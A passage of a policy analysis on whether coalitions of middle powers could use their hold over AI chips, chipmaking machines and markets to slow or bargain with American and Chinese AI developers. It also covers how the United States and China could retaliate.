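Even the EU might hesitate to enforce a burdensome rule. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a developer that objected to such a rule could quickly get the American government to intervene. Countries that supply AI can also pressure their customers by restricting access. In June 2026 a US directive cut foreign access to models made by Anthropic, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

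### Most holders are not the states that vote for limits

Most of the 130 states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons make no chips or chipmaking machines, host no large AI data centres and have modest markets. Among the states that do have some of these resources, Taiwan has no seat in the United Nations, Japan and South Korea have said they oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Saudi Arabia has abstained on every General Assembly resolution about them.

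In Europe, there is some overlap between the states that want limits and those with leverage over AI builders. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, which led the push for a weapons protocol, share in the EU's market power but cannot use it without the European Commission and the other members. Germany signed the call for control, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in every EUV machine. A government that wanted limits and had leverage would still have to persuade its own exporters.

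### How much a supply cut would slow the builders

Computing capacity is growing so fast that much of it is new. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If additions grow steadily at that rate, the total also doubles every nine months, so about half of all capacity is nine months old or less and another quarter is between nine and eighteen months old. This estimate ignores chips that have worn out. Growth was faster in 2023, about sixfold, which makes the recent share slightly higher.

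The table sets today's total computing power at 100 and compares steady growth with two kinds of cut. In the first, sales of chip-making machines stop everywhere, and existing factories keep producing computing power at today's rate. That adds about 69 every nine months, more than the 50 added in the past nine months, because output rose throughout that period. In the second, all sales of AI chips stop.

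| Months after the cut | No cut | Machine sales stop | Chip sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 200 | 169 | 100 |
| 18 | 400 | 239 | 100 |
| 27 | 800 | 308 | 100 |

A complete stop to chip sales would leave builders with half the capacity they expected after nine months and a quarter after eighteen. But their existing chips would keep running, and a company could move chips from serving customers to training its next model. If only sales of chipmaking machines stopped, builders would be just 15 percent short after nine months and would not fall to half of the expected total for about 22 months. In practice the delay would be longer, because designers could still get more computing power out of each wafer. A coalition would have to withstand retaliation for all that time before the stop had its main effect.

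Partial cuts in chip sales achieve less than their size suggests. If suppliers halved all future sales, the builders' total stock of chips would approach half of what it would otherwise have been. On this growth path, that would put them at most nine months behind, however long the cut lasted. Developers would also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

American export controls on China have faced the same limit. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had (BIS (2026)). Restricting existing capacity takes other measures, such as cutting off power or ending maintenance, and only the state where the data centre stands can cut off its power.

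A general supply cut would also hurt the two main builders unequally. American developers depend on Taiwanese, Korean and Dutch suppliers for nearly all of their best hardware, while the controls have already pushed China to make more of its own, though at a lower standard. The cut would therefore slow the United States more than China, and Washington would probably treat it as help for Beijing. A cut that hit only one side could leave that side worse off without slowing the race, as condemnation did in the racing example.

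### Proposals for coalitions of middle powers

#### Coalitions to stop the most dangerous development

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that want to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), propose the most forceful plan. Middle powers, meaning states with some influence but no frontier developer, would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the United States or China. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from outsiders. As a country moved towards more dangerous research, they would jointly increase the penalties, from tighter export controls to full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, treating the research as an imminent armed attack. The two organisations expect that each superpower would eventually see more to gain by joining than by staying isolated.

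The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. At market exchange rates, the European Union and India alone would just meet both conditions. Their coalition would have ASML, Zeiss and a very large market, but no advanced chip or memory factories comparable to Taiwan's or South Korea's. A coalition could therefore meet the threshold without several of the most important sources of leverage.

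Leicht considers the plan honest about what it would take to stop development from outside, but objects that it has "no off-ramps" and offers great rewards for defection. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all withheld supplies, Washington could offer the first to leave better access to AI, secure orders and military protection. Each member would fear being the last to hold out. Leicht calls using the chip lever "economically suicidal", though he thinks desperate governments might one day do it.

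Timing is another difficulty, because American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses if they believed that superintelligence was two to five years away and would bring a decisive advantage. Supporters answer that members could agree on heavy penalties for defectors, and that economic pressure could work if it began early. They also argue that no bribe would tempt a government that expected superintelligence to end its independence. The plan therefore depends on a belief that few governments have expressed.

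Other advocates of a halt would start with the two superpowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the United States and China as essential to any deal and says the terms must accommodate their strategic interests. It argues that if the two agreed, they could bring in other developers or prevent them from becoming a threat. This approach avoids the problem of small states defecting from an agreement but gives them no clear role in securing it.

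#### Coalitions to bargain for access

A second group of proposals would use the same levers to obtain AI. After the American directive on Anthropic's models, the Substack writer guywj proposed in *The Future's Not Set* a coalition that would pool Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Its members would bargain together for access to American frontier models. guywj concedes that ASML alone has given Europe almost no leverage, because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade. A coalition would have more leverage, but Washington might still break it up by pressuring members one at a time.

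In an essay, the research group Forethought proposes that middle powers host data centres and invest in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what governments now consider. It also suggests that middle powers could press for a pause in AI development, though it thinks the United States might refuse.

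Bargaining for access to frontier AI conflicts with bargaining for restraint in its military use. A coalition that wants access promises to keep supplying chips and to buy the models built with them, which gives developers more hardware and revenue. A coalition that wants restraint threatens to withhold both the chips and the purchases, and its members risk losing the access that the first coalition seeks. A government cannot use the same threat to withhold chips for both aims at once, and if it accepts access in return for supplying them, it gives up the threat.

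Leicht now favours a third course. He told Reed in an interview that he wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Success would reduce their dependence and add a competitor to the race. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) had earlier advised middle powers to compete in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments.

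More modest plans rely on small groups whose members contribute different things. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that such partnerships give middle powers more influence than trying to become self-sufficient. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance this kind of cooperation. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), is sceptical of the whole idea because he thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make them more so.

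### What the builders can do in return

The United States can withhold the chips that make a country useful as a data-centre host. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 1 percent of what the largest AI data centre held in August 2024. Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

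The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for customers with an American parent company. These countries can get chips most easily if American companies own the data centres there, which gives the host governments less to bargain with. Brazil leads the joint statements on autonomous weapons, and Singapore signed the call for control of frontier AI.

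Washington is also trying to make partners choose between coalitions. About two dozen countries have joined Pax Silica, which it launched in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and minerals. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a draft letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI, warning that joining China's rival organisation would exclude them from the American coalition. Kazakhstan had joined both. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) suggests that the rivalry gives such "swing countries" power, but also describes Kazakhstan as being in a "very precarious spot". A state that hedges can win better terms from two competitors that each want it as a supplier, but it gains nothing by asking both to slow down.

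Washington can use its security guarantees as leverage without issuing a new rule. Japan and South Korea host American troops, the Netherlands relies on NATO, and all three would have to weigh any cut in supplies against the risk of losing that protection. Offering access to American AI is easier for Washington than making threats, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that American promotion of AI abroad had concentrated on a few wealthy autocracies, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and had mostly overlooked countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya.

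China can retaliate too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports of the company's chips from China. The chips were cheap and simple, but European carmakers had no quick substitute and ran short. The Dutch suspended their order within weeks.

Washington is pressing the Netherlands over the chip-making machines it still sells to China. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on chip-making equipment or face direct American enforcement. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines already in China, which the company expects to provide about a fifth of its sales this year. Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill that Congress is due to consider in December. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told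 parliament on 26 November that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

Sjoerdsma is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and says the EU could consider countermeasures if it passes (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters). The coalition proposals call for this kind of European cooperation, but its purpose here is to let ASML keep selling.
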